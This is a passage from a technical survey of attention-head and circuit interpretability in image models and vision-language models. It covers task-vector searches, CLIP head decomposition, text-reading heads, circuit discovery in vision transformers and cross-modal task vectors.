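The main method gives the model only the query, in its usual corner, and uses a search to choose which heads' outputs to replace with their averages for the task. To keep the search manageable, Hojel and colleagues grouped positions into three regions: the CLS token, the query's 49 tokens and the blank's 49 tokens. Each head has a switch $\alpha_i$ for each region, which is 1 if the average replaces the head's output and 0 if not. The encoder has 384 heads and two regions, and the decoder has 128 heads and three regions, so there are $384 \times 2 + 128 \times 3 = 1{,}152$ switches.

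The search learns a probability $\sigma(\theta_i)$ for each switch, where $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The objective is the expected loss when the switches are drawn at random with these probabilities:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\alpha \sim p_\theta}\big[\,\ell\big(y,\, F(x \mid \alpha)\big)\big]$$

Here $x$ is a query, $y$ its correct output, $F(x \mid \alpha)$ the model's output with the chosen replacements, and $\ell$ the error. A switch is either on or off, so there is no slope to follow in $\alpha$ itself. REINFORCE, a standard algorithm from reinforcement learning, instead estimates the slope in $\theta$ from sampled runs:

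$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_i} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\ell \cdot (\alpha_i - \sigma(\theta_i))\,\big]$$

Take two switches, A and B, that reduce the error only when both are on. Suppose that both probabilities are 0.5 and that four samples happen to cover the four combinations:

| A | B | Error | Contribution to the slope for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 0.3 | 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 |
| on | off | 0.7 | 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 |
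| off | on | 0.7 | 0.7 × (-0.5) = -0.35 |
| off | off | 0.7 | 0.7 × (-0.5) = -0.35 |

The average is -0.05, so raising $\theta_A$ lowers the expected error, and by symmetry so does raising $\theta_B$. The next samples will have both switches on slightly more often. Starting with both off, turning on only A or only B would have shown no effect.

The search started with every $\theta_i$ at -1, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.27. Each step used ten images with known answers and 32 random settings of the switches per image, for a total of 320 runs of the model. The search ran for 600 steps. The researchers saved a snapshot every 50 steps and kept the one that performed best on held-out images.

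### Results on four tasks

Besides segmentation, the tasks were brightening a darkened photograph, colouring a grey one and filling in a missing square. For these three, the table gives the mean squared error of the pixels, so lower is better. All figures are averages over four sets of 1,000 prompts.

| Method | Segmentation (overlap) | Brightening (error) | Colouring (error) | Filling in (error) |
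|---|---|---|---|---|
| One example, nothing replaced | 0.338 | 0.685 | 0.618 | 0.550 |
| Random places | 0.170 | 3.000 | 3.025 | 2.350 |
| Places with the highest variance scores | 0.150 | 4.875 | 4.250 | 3.900 |
| Ranking by individual effect, as for text | 0.230 | 0.825 | 0.895 | 1.750 |
| REINFORCE, same places for all tasks | 0.325 | 0.492 | 0.502 | 0.558 |
| REINFORCE, separate places for each task | 0.353 | 0.458 | 0.453 | 0.480 |

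When the averages were inserted at places chosen separately for each task, the model did better without an example than it normally does with one. Leaving out the example shortened the input and reduced computation by 22.5%. When all tasks had to share the same places and differed only in the averages inserted, the model's performance on segmentation and inpainting was about the same as with an example, and its performance on the other two tasks was better. This resembles the findings on text, where one set of function-vector heads serves many tasks.

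The averages make the segmentation result look stronger than it is. The overlap rose by 0.03 on two of the four sets and didn't change on the other two. The last row of the table also appears to combine two versions of the search, one with a switch for each region and one with a switch for each token, taking the better result for each task. The region version had an overlap of 0.338, the same as with one example, and only the token version exceeded it.

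Switches for whole heads, which replace a head's output at all positions together, worked much worse than switches for regions. The overlap was about 0.245, and errors on the other tasks were roughly twice as high. This is probably because the averages contain almost nothing about the query, so replacing a head's output at the query's positions erases whatever that head had extracted from the image. Replacing it at the blank may not do this harm. The useful unit is therefore a head at certain positions, as it is for function vectors, although in text the position is always the last one.

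Replacements in the decoder alone gave an average overlap of 0.31, those in the encoder alone gave 0.125, and those in both gave 0.325. Hojel and colleagues conclude that intervening in both is essential and that, unlike in language models, task vectors are spread through the whole network. For segmentation, however, the encoder added very little. The low figure for the encoder alone is also hard to interpret because the decoder, which normally has access to the example's tokens, had neither those tokens nor any inserted averages in this test.

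### Is the text method really worse for images?

The ranking by individual effect scored only 0.230 on segmentation, but the comparison with REINFORCE isn't quite fair. Hojel and colleagues always inserted the top 25% of activations in this ranking, whereas Todd and colleagues kept about 2% of a language model's heads. REINFORCE could select any number of replacements and directly minimised the task error. The ranking may have done badly because Hojel and colleagues inserted too many activations, rather than because it missed joint effects.

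The search also beat the ranking on text. When Llama 2 7B had to name a country's capital without examples in the prompt, it reached 83% accuracy with the ranking and 95% with the search, the same as its accuracy with ten examples. When it had to put verbs into the past tense, it reached 88% with the ranking and 98% with the search. Learning the places jointly therefore seems to help in general, and its advantage on images is not evidence that image models represent tasks in a more scattered way.

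### Steering the model and explaining it

The prompted model was given one example, while the search used ten images with their correct outputs and almost 200,000 runs of the model. Outperforming the prompted model shows that these activations can steer the model towards a task, but not that the model solves the task this way when given an example.

The result is still stronger evidence than one from a vector trained from scratch, such as those that Yang, Cho and colleagues used on Llama 3.1, because every inserted value is an average from real prompted runs. But the search could choose a combination of replacements that never occurs in such a run. An obvious control would be to repeat the search with averages from a different task, or from all tasks pooled. If the model still segmented well, the choice of where to insert the averages would explain the result. Hojel and colleagues also didn't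 remove these activations while an example was present, which would test whether the model needs them. Nor did they insert one task's averages when the example showed another task, as Hendel and colleagues did with text.

Some of the inserted activations may encode the grid layout rather than a task. Without the example, the model lacks this layout, and Hojel and colleagues suggest that inserting activations at the highest-scoring places failed because the model needs other activations that carry it.

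The prompted model is also a fairly weak baseline. Bar and colleagues report that specialised systems trained on thousands of labelled segmentations scored 0.51 to 0.71 on the same kind of test. On colouring, even a search limited to randomly chosen layers had a lower error than the prompted model (0.568 against 0.618).

Pixel error is part of the problem, because it favours dull guesses over vivid ones that might be wrong. In Bar and colleagues' experiments, a simpler model that predicts pixels directly had a lower colouring error than MAE-VQGAN (0.43 against 0.67), but its images were blurrier and scored worse on a measure of perceived similarity. Hojel and colleagues' method sometimes gave muted or blurry results, and they thought the error measure might be the cause. The prompted model also gave some photographs overly bright colours, probably because of the particular example. Averaging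 over many examples would remove such effects, and this could explain much of the improvement even if the model did not identify the task any better.

### Does the model match the query to the example?

In an image version of induction, the model would fill each square of the blank by looking at the corresponding square of the query, finding a similar square in the example input, and copying what the example output shows at that place. If the query square shows a cat's ear and the ear in the example is white in the output, the model would paint white. It would copy from seven squares to the right of the match, whereas induction in text copies from one token after it.

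Hojel and colleagues didn't test for this kind of matching, and their task vectors could hardly reveal it, because averaging over many examples removes the details that matching needs. The vectors work because none of the four tasks depends much on the particular example. Brightening, for instance, is the same operation whichever photograph is used. Adding a real example to the vectors reduced the error on the filling-in task from 0.480 to 0.454 but made results on the other three tasks slightly worse. A proper test would need tasks in which the example supplies part of the answer, as the arbitrary "Foo" and "Bar" labels do for language models.

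A benchmark by Halady, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Quo Vadis, Visual In-Context Learning?*, comes closer to this. They tested six models with one example on 106 combinations of tasks and datasets, including medical scans and underwater photographs. In the segmentation tasks, each class of object had its own colour, which a model had to take from the example. Only MAE-VQGAN and SD-VICL did so. The others used the colours they had learned in training. Halady and colleagues conclude that most such models use the example only to select among tasks they already know.

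They suggest that MAE-VQGAN is different because the figures it was trained on vary so much in layout that it had to learn which parts correspond, while models trained on regular grids or sequences did not. This fits the experiments on image-label sequences, where the training data determined whether a model used the context. But the six models differ in many other ways, and the benchmark didn't include an analysis of their internals.

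Other observations are mixed. Bar and colleagues averaged attention from one blank square across MAE-VQGAN's heads and found that it was highest on the matching area of the query. When they rearranged the grid, the attention moved accordingly. The model can evidently find where in the query to look, but this attention doesn't match the query to the example, and averaging could hide a few heads that do. *Stable Diffusion Models are Secretly Good at Visual In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that an earlier model struggled even when its example was the query itself with the correct answer, which should be the easiest case for induction, like a literal repeat in text.

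The same work introduced SD-VICL, which needs no extra training. It changes the self-attention of an existing image generator so that correspondences between the query and the example shape the output. SD-VICL ranked first of the six in Halady and colleagues' benchmark, so matching between images is useful when researchers build it in. This result does not show whether a model learns to do such matching with particular heads.

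### Head-level studies of other image models

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have looked for induction heads in an image-only model that learns tasks from example images. There also seems to be no later study of individual heads in such models comparable to Hojel and colleagues' work. Neither kind of study seems to exist for Painter, a vision transformer trained on grids from labelled datasets, or LVM, a 7-billion-parameter model that treats images as sequences of visual tokens and predicts the next one. LVM would be a natural place to start because it processes tokens in order and has a fixed vocabulary, so researchers could measure an induction score on repeated random visual tokens almost as they do for text.

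Researchers have studied heads for other purposes in diffusion transformers, which generate images or video by gradually removing noise. Ge, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chimera*, describe "local heads" in the image generator FLUX.2 and the video generator Wan2.2 as the visual analogue of previous-token heads. *Denoise to Track* (2025) reports that single heads in a related video model, rather than whole layers, carry information about which points in different frames correspond. An induction circuit would need both kinds of head, one that reads neighbours and one that finds matches. Neither study shows that such heads work together or that they help a model learn from examples.

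Ablation can identify heads with a specific function in these models. In *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers* (2026), blocking one head's attention to the words for a spatial relation, such as "below", cut the share of images with the right arrangement from 67% to 33%. Doing the same to other heads made almost no difference. The prompts were plain descriptions without worked examples.

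A less successful ablation shows how much the result can depend on the measure. *Temporal-Attention Head Specialization During Video Diffusion Training* (2026) followed heads that became specialised as a video model learned. The researchers predicted that removing these heads would make consecutive frames fit together less well. Removing them had no detectable effect on 32 clips, and removing random heads seemed to improve the fit. Both interventions also reduced motion, and frames that barely change are easier to line up, so the researchers drew no causal conclusion in either direction.

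*Vision-Language Binding in In-Context Image Generation* (2026) is the work closest to learning from images in the prompt. It applies activation patching to image editing in FLUX.2. The researchers transfer the activations of text tokens from one edit to another, or block attention to the reference image. They intervene on whole groups of tokens rather than single heads, and they specify the task with a written instruction instead of an example pair.

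## Attention heads and circuits in image encoders

An image encoder receives no worked examples, so it has no obvious use for induction or function-vector heads. Methods developed for language models can still show what its heads do. Most encoders take their output from a single position, the CLS token. This makes them easier to study in one respect than the inpainting model, which has no final token.

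Most of this work concerns CLIP, which consists of an image encoder and a text encoder trained together on captioned images. Training moves the vector for an image closer to the vector for its caption and away from the vectors for other captions. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares the photograph's vector with the vectors for captions such as "An image of a zebra" and "An image of a church", and picks the closest. The open versions range from ViT-B, with 144 heads in its image encoder, to ViT-bigG, with 576.

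### CLIP's output as a sum over heads

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, used the residual sum to divide CLIP's image vector among its components. CLIP multiplies the final CLS vector by a matrix $P$ to move it into the space that images share with text. The same matrix can be applied to each term of the sum, so head $h$ in layer $\ell$ contributes

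$$c_{\ell,h} = \sum_{i=0}^{N} \alpha_i\, P\, W_O W_V\, z_i$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is the head's attention from the CLS token to position $i$, $z_i$ is the head's residual-stream input at that position, and $W_O W_V$ is its output-value matrix. Each contribution is in the same space as text vectors, so its dot product with the vector for "An image of a zebra" measures how much the head moves the image's representation towards that description.

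Gandelsman and colleagues tested which terms matter by replacing contributions with their averages over the ImageNet photographs. Replacing the contributions of all the MLPs lowered ViT-L's accuracy only from 75.3% to 74.1%. Replacing the early attention layers' contributions also made little difference, but accuracy fell sharply once the replacements included the last four attention layers.

These figures cover only what a component adds *directly* to the output. The late heads still received their normal input from the MLPs and early layers. The experiment is therefore similar to path patching with the output as the receiver, and it doesn't show that CLIP could work without its MLPs. In GPT-2 small, the MLPs were necessary for the indirect-object task.

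### Labelling heads with text

Because the contributions can be compared with text, Gandelsman and colleagues could look for descriptions that explain what varies in a head's output. Their algorithm, TextSpan, works as follows:

1. Collect the head's contributions on many images.
2. Compare them with each of 3,498 candidate descriptions, mostly written by ChatGPT, and pick the description whose dot products vary most between images.
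3. Remove that direction from the contributions and from the other descriptions.
4. Repeat until there are enough descriptions.

Suppose that a head contributes (3, 1), (3, -1), (-3, 1) and (-3, -1) on four images, and that the candidates are "red" (1, 0), "crimson" (0.9, 0.1) and "round" (0, 1). The variances are 9, 7.3 and 1, so TextSpan picks "red" first. Without step 3, it would then pick "crimson", a near-synonym of "red". Step 3 reduces the variance for "crimson" to 0.01 and leaves the variance for "round" at 1, so TextSpan picks "round" instead.

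The researchers ran this on the 64 heads in the last four layers of ViT-L. Some heads had a clear theme:

| Layer and head | Two of the top five descriptions | Theme |
|---|---|---|
| 22, 11 | "A charcoal gray color", "Sepia-toned photograph" | colour |
| 22, 1 | "A semicircular arch", "An isosceles triangle" | shape |
| 22, 2 | "Urban park greenery", "Cozy home interior" | location |
| 23, 10 | "Image with six subjects", "Image with four people" | counting |
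| 22, 8 | "A photo with the letter V", "A photo with the letter F" | letters |

Other heads had no single theme. Gandelsman and colleagues suggest that these heads may have no coherent role, that the candidate descriptions may not have included the right one, or that several heads may share a role.

TextSpan returns a list of descriptions for any head, so the list alone doesn't show that the head has a specific role. Keeping only the part of each head's output that lay along its 60 descriptions, and replacing the rest with its average, gave an accuracy of 72.8%. The descriptions therefore capture most of what CLIP uses to classify images. But a label such as "colour" comes from the first few of the 60, and the others may have little to do with colour.

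A better test of the labels used Waterbirds, a set of pictures that place water birds and land birds on either kind of background. Models tend to classify the bird by its background, so removing the location heads' contributions should improve accuracy if those heads carry information about the background. In ViT-L, removing them raised accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background from 47.7% to 72.9%, while removing ten random heads raised it to 57.7% in the best of five attempts. The advantage of removing location heads over random ones was smaller in ViT-B (57.5% against 52.3%) and ViT-H (43.3% against 37.0%).

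Grouping the same terms by position instead of by head shows which parts of an image the output depends on. In one photograph, the strongest description for a location head was "Photo taken in Paris, France", and the image patches responsible for it showed the Eiffel Tower. Maps made this way correctly classified 75.2% of pixels as object or background, compared with 70.3% for the best earlier method tested.

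### Heads that read words in images

Writing in an image can fool CLIP. If someone sticks a note with the word "pizza" on a dog, CLIP may classify the photograph as a pizza. *Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) traced these errors to particular attention heads.

They first trained simple classifiers to predict either the object or the written word from the CLS token after each layer. Information about the object built up gradually, while information about the word was almost absent at first and rose steeply in the second half of the model. Attention layers increased both kinds of information and MLPs tended to reduce them, so they focused on attention heads.

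Their typographic attention score is the image counterpart of the induction score. It is the share of the CLS token's attention to image patches that falls on patches containing text. If 0.5 of the CLS token's attention in a head goes to itself, 0.3 to text and 0.2 to the rest of the image, the head's score is 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. They measured it on 10,000 photographs with text added at the bottom. A few heads, all in the second half of the model, scored far above the others.

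Like the induction score, this score measures only attention. A head could score well just because it attends more to the bottom of the picture, or while attending mostly to the CLS token and so moving very little information. Hufe and colleagues therefore used the score only to rank the heads. Going down the ranking, they set each head's output at the CLS token to zero and kept the change if it improved accuracy on images with misleading words. These words were in random places, so attending more to the bottom of the picture would not have been enough for a head to qualify. They stopped before ordinary accuracy fell by one percentage point, or after ten heads in a row brought no improvement.

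The procedure selected 8 of the 144 heads in ViT-B and between 24 and 29 in the four larger models. Ablating these heads raised accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes with misleading words by 17 to 22 points (from 46.9% to 66.8% in ViT-B). Accuracy also rose on photographs of real handwritten notes, which the researchers had not used to select heads. An ablation can lower accuracy by damaging the model in general, but such damage is unlikely to explain a rise of this size.

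A second experiment kept the heads in place but raised or lowered their attention to the image patches. The more they attended to the patches, the more often the written word decided the answer. In normal operation, the highest-scoring head in ViT-B appears to adjust its attention in this way. It attends mostly to the CLS token when there is no text and shifts to the image when there is. Some ordinary photographs also triggered this shift, and many of them contained watermarks or copyright notices.

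The selected heads account for only part of the problem. In ViT-B, misleading words lowered accuracy by 27.4 points, and ablating the heads restored 19.9 of them, or 73%. In ViT-G the share was 60%. Finding the text with separate software and blurring it worked better in every model. Ablating the heads also damaged the models' general ability to read, lowering accuracy on a word-recognition test by 8 to 30 points. This is a drawback for users, but it supports the claim that these heads read text.

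Hufe and colleagues point out that the defence may not work for vision-language models. The defence blocks text only on its way to the CLS token, and many vision-language models also use the image patch vectors.

### Why circuit search is harder with images

Ablating a head doesn't show which other components it depends on. ACDC and attribution patching can, but both need a corrupted version of the input. Replacing one word with another is enough in text, but a zebra in a photograph covers many image patches, and no ready-made substitute removes it while leaving everything else unchanged.

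Images also contain more tokens than the short sentences in most circuit studies. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) notes that a vision transformer processes hundreds of image patches, so tracing every connection between them would produce circuits far too large for people to understand. Murphy (2026), in *From independent patches to coordinated attention*, points out that attention between image patches is unrestricted, unlike attention in a language model.

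Many image tasks are also loosely defined. The indirect-object task has one right answer and one tempting wrong one, and a model needs both names to choose. A model can recognise a zebra from its stripes, its outline or the grassland around it. Murphy's experiment suggests how far separate clues can go. He trained small vision transformers with a penalty on the information that each head could write:

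$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{classification}} + \beta \sum_{\ell,i} D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(z_i^\ell)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The second term penalizes the information that the attention update at image patch $i$ in layer $\ell$ passes to the rest of the model, and a larger $\beta$ increases the penalty. An ordinary model reached 78.2% on 100 ImageNet classes, while a model without attention, which averages predictions from isolated image patches, reached 69.2%. If most of the evidence for a class is local, a search for "the zebra circuit" may find many pieces of partial evidence instead of a few decisive heads.

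### Erasing the object

Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, adapted ACDC to vision transformers. Their method, Vi-CD, looks for the connections that a model needs to recognise one class:

1. Take 128 photographs of the class that the model classifies correctly.
2. Make a corrupted copy of each by cutting out the object and filling the hole with plausible background.
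3. Remove connections one at a time, as ACDC does, but judge each by its effect on the logit of the class.
4. Run the model with only the remaining connections carrying clean values, and measure its accuracy.

Filling the hole matters because a black patch would be unlike anything in training and might disrupt the model for reasons unrelated to the missing zebra. Swapping words works better than adding noise in a language model for the same reason. But because the background is the same in both versions, connections that carry only background information appear unimportant and drop out. A model might use grassland as a clue to zebras, and the circuit would not show it.

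Żukowska and colleagues also simplified the graph. ACDC gives every head separate inputs for its queries, keys and values. With 12 layers of 12 heads, as in both GPT-2 small and ViT-B, that makes 32,491 possible connections. Vi-CD gives all the heads in a layer one shared input but keeps their outputs separate, which leaves 2,041 connections by the same count.

This makes the search computationally practical, but the circuit no longer shows which head in a layer uses a connection, or whether the head uses it in its queries, keys or values. The induction circuit is defined by this kind of connection, from a previous-token head's output to an induction head's keys. Vi-CD could therefore find that the two layers are connected without showing that the circuit does induction. It also treats all image positions together, whereas the indirect-object circuit depended heavily on where each head acted.

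In a ViT-B trained to classify ImageNet photographs, circuits maintained nearly full accuracy on their class with fewer than 10% of the connections. Circuits from the next-best method, attribution patching with integrated gradients, needed about ten times as many connections for comparable accuracy. Plain attribution patching did little better than removing connections at random. The methods ranked similarly on CLIP.

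Accuracy on a single class is a lenient test, because a circuit that favoured "zebra" for every image would also pass. Żukowska and colleagues partly address this by merging the circuits for two classes, and the merged circuit could tell the classes apart without further training. The circuits also reflect similarities between classes. The Pembroke corgi circuit shared more connections with the Cardigan corgi circuit than with the revolver circuit, which was closest to the circuits for rifles.

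### Steering the text-reading circuit

Żukowska and colleagues also searched for the circuit behind CLIP's misreading of words. Because they were studying the error, they used the image with the misleading word as the clean input and the same image without the word as the corrupted input.

Instead of deleting the circuit, they edited the outputs of the components in it. For each component, they averaged the difference between its output with and without the word, which gives a direction $v$. They then removed that direction from its output $h$ wherever it was present:

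$$h' = h - \alpha\,\max(0, c)\,v, \qquad c = \frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

For example, if $h$ is (3, 4), $v$ is (1, 0) and the strength $\alpha$ is 1, then $c$ is 3 and the edited output is (0, 4). If $h$ had a negative component along $v$, the edit would not change it.

The table gives the results in percent, averaged over 13 words that had proved effective at fooling the model.

| Placement of the text | Misread, before | Misread, after | Accuracy without text, before | Accuracy without text, after |
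|---|---|---|---|---|
| One large word | 39.1 | 2.8 | 57.0 | 55.8 |
| Many small words | 39.4 | 1.6 | 57.1 | 55.7 |
| Around the border | 39.5 | 3.1 | 57.1 | 49.9 |

The researchers chose the edit strength at which misreadings fell by about 90%, so the size of the fall partly reflects that choice. The small loss of accuracy is more informative, though the loss was larger with text around the border. Editing the same number of random connections reduced misreadings much less for a similar loss of accuracy. Editing only connections outside the circuit sometimes increased misreadings.

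Żukowska and colleagues prevented many misreadings by editing early layers alone, which seems to conflict with Hufe and colleagues' finding that the relevant heads are in the second half of the model. However, Hufe and colleagues looked only at the CLS token, while Żukowska and colleagues edited every position. Early layers could process the letters at the image patches where they appear, and later heads could then carry the result to the CLS token. Both findings fit this account, but neither study tested the whole process.

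### Redundancy or an unstable search?

When Żukowska and colleagues repeated the search with other photographs of the same class, they got a somewhat different circuit. The overlap, measured as the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in at least one, was usually between 0.6 and 0.8. Two circuits of 100 connections each would share 75 at an overlap of 0.6 and about 89 at 0.8. Two random selections of 10% of a model's connections would have an overlap of only about 0.05, so chance clearly doesn't explain the similarity between the circuits.

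Żukowska and colleagues attribute the remaining differences to redundancy in the model, in which several partly overlapping sets of connections can do the same job and each run finds one of them. The backup heads in GPT-2 small make this plausible, but the researchers' own stability tests suggest that the method is at least partly responsible. Overlap rose steadily as they increased the number of photographs from 8 to 128. Since the model didn't change, some of the variation must come from small samples. Connections that start at attention heads were the least stable, and most of them appeared in fewer than half of the runs, so claims about individual heads are among the least secure that these circuits could support.

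Redundancy alone also wouldn't make the runs differ. If two connections are interchangeable and the search always visits them in the same order, it will remove the first, because the second makes up for it, and then keep the second. This will happen in every run unless chance differences in the sample change the result.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, blame the method. Three of the five work at the same institute as Żukowska and colleagues, and two of those three are authors of both papers. Anani and colleagues argue that circuit searches overfit to the examples, and propose to rerun any search on many random subsets of the images, keeping only the components that it selects consistently. If each image is left out with probability $p$ and a component must appear in more than a share $\tau$ of the runs, the decision to include it is guaranteed, with high confidence,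 to survive any

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

additions, removals or replacements of images. With $p$ and $\tau$ both at 0.9, $r$ is 4.

The remaining circuits were smaller and often more accurate. On unfamiliar kinds of images, accuracy improved by up to 56% with up to 41% fewer neurons. In one example, the method kept neurons that respond to a crocodile's teeth and dropped some that respond to birds. These results count against redundancy as the main explanation for the instability. If a model had two interchangeable routes and each appeared in half the runs, dropping everything unstable would remove both, and accuracy should fall. But the image circuits in this study consist of neurons, so connections between heads and MLPs could behave differently.

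Research on language models has found the same ambiguity. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) found that circuits change when researchers resample the prompts. This is consistent with there being several valid circuits, but the paper could not rule out that a few borderline connections caused the changes. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied the analysis choices for one task in GPT-2 small. The resulting circuits had an instability score of 0.27, compared with 0.42 for random circuits of the same size.

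Some of the variation may come from the inputs. According to *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026), a better search method reduces the differences between circuits found from different samples of similar prompts, but differently worded prompts do activate different circuits. Photographs of one class vary at least as much as wordings of one question, so a close-up of a zebra's head and a distant herd might well activate different circuits too.

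A direct test of redundancy could start from the full model and delete the connections found only in one run, separately delete those found only in another, and then delete both sets together. If the routes are interchangeable, the model should still perform the task after either deletion alone, but not when both sets are removed.

### Learned features instead of heads

A head or neuron often does several unrelated things, which makes a circuit built from such parts hard to read. Many researchers now use learned features instead. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation $x$ as a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

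$$z = \operatorname{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

TopK keeps only the $k$ largest entries of $z$, and training minimizes the difference between $\hat{x}$ and $x$. Each entry of $z$ is a feature, which people interpret by looking at the images that activate it most. A transcoder is similar, but is trained to predict an MLP's output from its input.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* applies sparse autoencoders to every layer of CLIP, DINOv2 (which was trained on images alone) and an ordinary classifier. The researchers interpreted about 6,600 features by hand. Early features responded to colours and lines, and later ones to object parts and whole objects. The division of images into patches also affected the features. For example, one early feature for L-shaped corners responded only when the corner fitted within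 a single patch.

They then linked features across layers with a form of attribution patching. For a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, the circuit began with features for green, added round shapes in layer 6 and round fruit in layer 8, and reached a feature specific to Granny Smiths in layer 9. In the ordinary classifier, such circuits averaged 94% faithfulness, compared with 61% for circuits of neurons and 30% for random features. Another circuit showed that the model partly recognised freight cars by their graffiti. Removing such features in seven classes made the model better at distinguishing the object itself from things that usually appear with it, with almost no loss of overall accuracy.

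These results depended on correcting the gradients, which are noisy in vision transformers. Without the correction, faithfulness was 74% in the classifier and fell from 82% to 52% in CLIP. Noisy gradients may also explain why attribution patching did so much worse than Vi-CD, which measures the effect of each connection directly. If so, Vi-CD's tenfold advantage reflects the noise in uncorrected gradients more than a general weakness of gradient methods.

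To keep the circuits readable, the researchers averaged each feature over all positions and followed only the residual stream. They acknowledge that this doesn't explain what the attention layers do. A circuit can show that "green" and "round" lead to "Granny Smith" without showing which heads combined them.

Joseph and colleagues' open-source toolkit, Prisma, gives more than 75 image and video models a common interface for recording and changing activations, and supplies over 80 trained sparse autoencoders. Żukowska and colleagues used it to run the attribution-patching methods that they compared with Vi-CD. Joseph and colleagues also found that more than 500 features were active at each image patch in CLIP, compared with 12 to 74 per token in GPT-2 small. This poses a further difficulty, because a circuit that keeps only a few features leaves out a great deal. Part of the reason for the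 higher count may be that this CLIP model divides an image into only about 50 tokens, so each has to hold more. Images may also contain more information, or training methods designed for text may suit them poorly.

Replacing parts of a model with learned features tests how much those features miss. Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, trained transcoders that rebuild each MLP's output in CLIP from features in the same and earlier layers. These captured about 85% to 95% of the variance. CLIP's accuracy held up when the transcoders replaced the MLPs in late layers, or in all layers at the CLS token only. Replacing more of the model is harder because errors in one layer feed into the next. At image patches, each MLP's output came mostly from features in its own layer, while at the CLS token it came from features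 in many layers.

*Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examines how image encoders recognise concepts with no visible form, such as anger. The researchers collected about 270,000 icons for 1,355 abstract concepts and traced transcoder features in CLIP and DINOv2. The circuits often reached the concept through something concrete, such as fire for "angry". The researchers call this metonymic, after the figure of speech in which one thing stands for a related one. CLIP processed icons that spelled out the word through a separate route, from shapes to text, which agrees with the evidence for dedicated text-reading heads. This route was much weaker in DINOv2.

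The labels on these circuits call for some caution because Ding and colleagues allowed a feature to carry only labels for things that another model had listed as present in the icon. A feature that is active on a burning face can therefore easily be labelled "fire". To check the links between features and concepts, they had three people judge 300 of them. Of the links on which a majority agreed, 45.6% were metonymic and 74.6% had some specific relation to the concept, compared with 22.9% when they paired features with the wrong concepts.

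They also added noise to the features on the strongest paths. At one noise level, adding noise to features that carried half of the circuit's total weight cut the probability of the right concept to about a seventh. The same noise on random features had almost no effect. But the circuits alone were not sufficient. The researchers had to restore another 3% to 4% of the strongly active features outside the circuits to bring the concept's score nearly back to normal.

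## Text and image circuits inside vision-language models

A vision-language model can do the same task on a sentence and on a photograph, so researchers can compare the attention heads it uses for each. In most of these models, an adapter converts the image encoder's output into the format of text embeddings, and a language decoder processes the resulting image tokens together with the text.

Nearly all the heads that researchers have compared are in the decoder, which in many models began as a trained text-only language model. A head that handles both text and images may therefore have developed its function during text training and later received images in a format it could already process. Gonon and colleagues showed that this kind of reuse is possible. Heads they had trained on random vectors later matched handwritten characters. But a model trained only on images might not develop the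 same heads.

### A task vector from text, used on an image

Luo and colleagues tested in three models whether a task vector from text examples works on image queries. LLaVA-v1.5 and Idefics2 join an image encoder to an existing language model. Mantis-Fuyu is based on a single transformer trained on images and text together, with no separate image encoder. The tasks were to give a country's capital or currency, an animal's Latin name or the word for its young, and a food's colour or flavour.

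The researchers extracted each vector as Hendel and colleagues had done, from five text examples, and inserted it while the model processed an image alone. They chose the layer on 30 queries per task and tested on 100 others. The table gives average accuracy in percent. (LLaVA-v1.5 can't learn from image examples.)

| Method | LLaVA-v1.5 | Mantis-Fuyu | Idefics2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image query alone | 0 | 0 | 1 |
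| Text examples in the prompt | 18 | 9 | 18 |
| Image examples in the prompt | – | 18 | 43 |
| Vector from image examples | – | 20 | 31 |
| Vector from text examples | 32 | 31 | 51 |

With a text vector, Idefics2 was right 61% of the time on the capitals task. Always giving the most common answer among the examples would score 14%, so the vector clearly had an effect. The vector contained nothing about the query, so the model must have taken the country from the image and the task from the vector.

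Idefics2 averages higher with text examples than with image examples entirely because of one task, the names of young animals. On that task, the text vector scored 62% and image examples in the prompt scored 12%. Over the other five tasks, the averages were 48% and 49%, respectively.

Text examples did much worse when they stayed in the prompt. The models then tended to describe the image or repeat the input instead of doing the task. A model can therefore respond to a task vector from text even when it fails to apply text examples in its prompt to an image. But on three tasks from a standard set of questions about photographs, such as naming the colour of a shirt, Idefics2 did better with text examples in the prompt (63%) than with image examples (52%).

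Runs without any intervention give better evidence that the model itself uses a shared encoding. Luo and colleagues converted Idefics2's state at the last colon into words, layer by layer. Whether the examples were text or images, the first half of the layers gave the colon itself, the next 40% gave words for the task, such as "headquarters" for capitals, and the last 10% gave the answer. In a middle layer, the states at the colon grouped by task across both modalities, although the two food tasks overlapped, while the states at the examples' own tokens grouped by modality. The decoded words did differ for flavours, where text examples gave "flavor" and "taste" but image examples gave "yes", "none" and "anger".

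Luo and colleagues also took vectors from the text-only models that LLaVA-v1.5 and Idefics2 started from. When given the same text examples, the text-only and vision-language models produced vectors with cosine similarities of 0.95 for LLaVA-v1.5 and 0.89 for Idefics2, compared with 0.58 for mismatched vectors. On image queries, the text-only models' vectors worked at least as well as the vision-language models' own (37% against 32% in LLaVA-v1.5, and 52% against 51% in Idefics2). In these two models, the task encoding therefore existed before any training on images. Mantis-Fuyu had no such text-only predecessor, so models can also acquire an encoding that works for both text and images without inheriting it.

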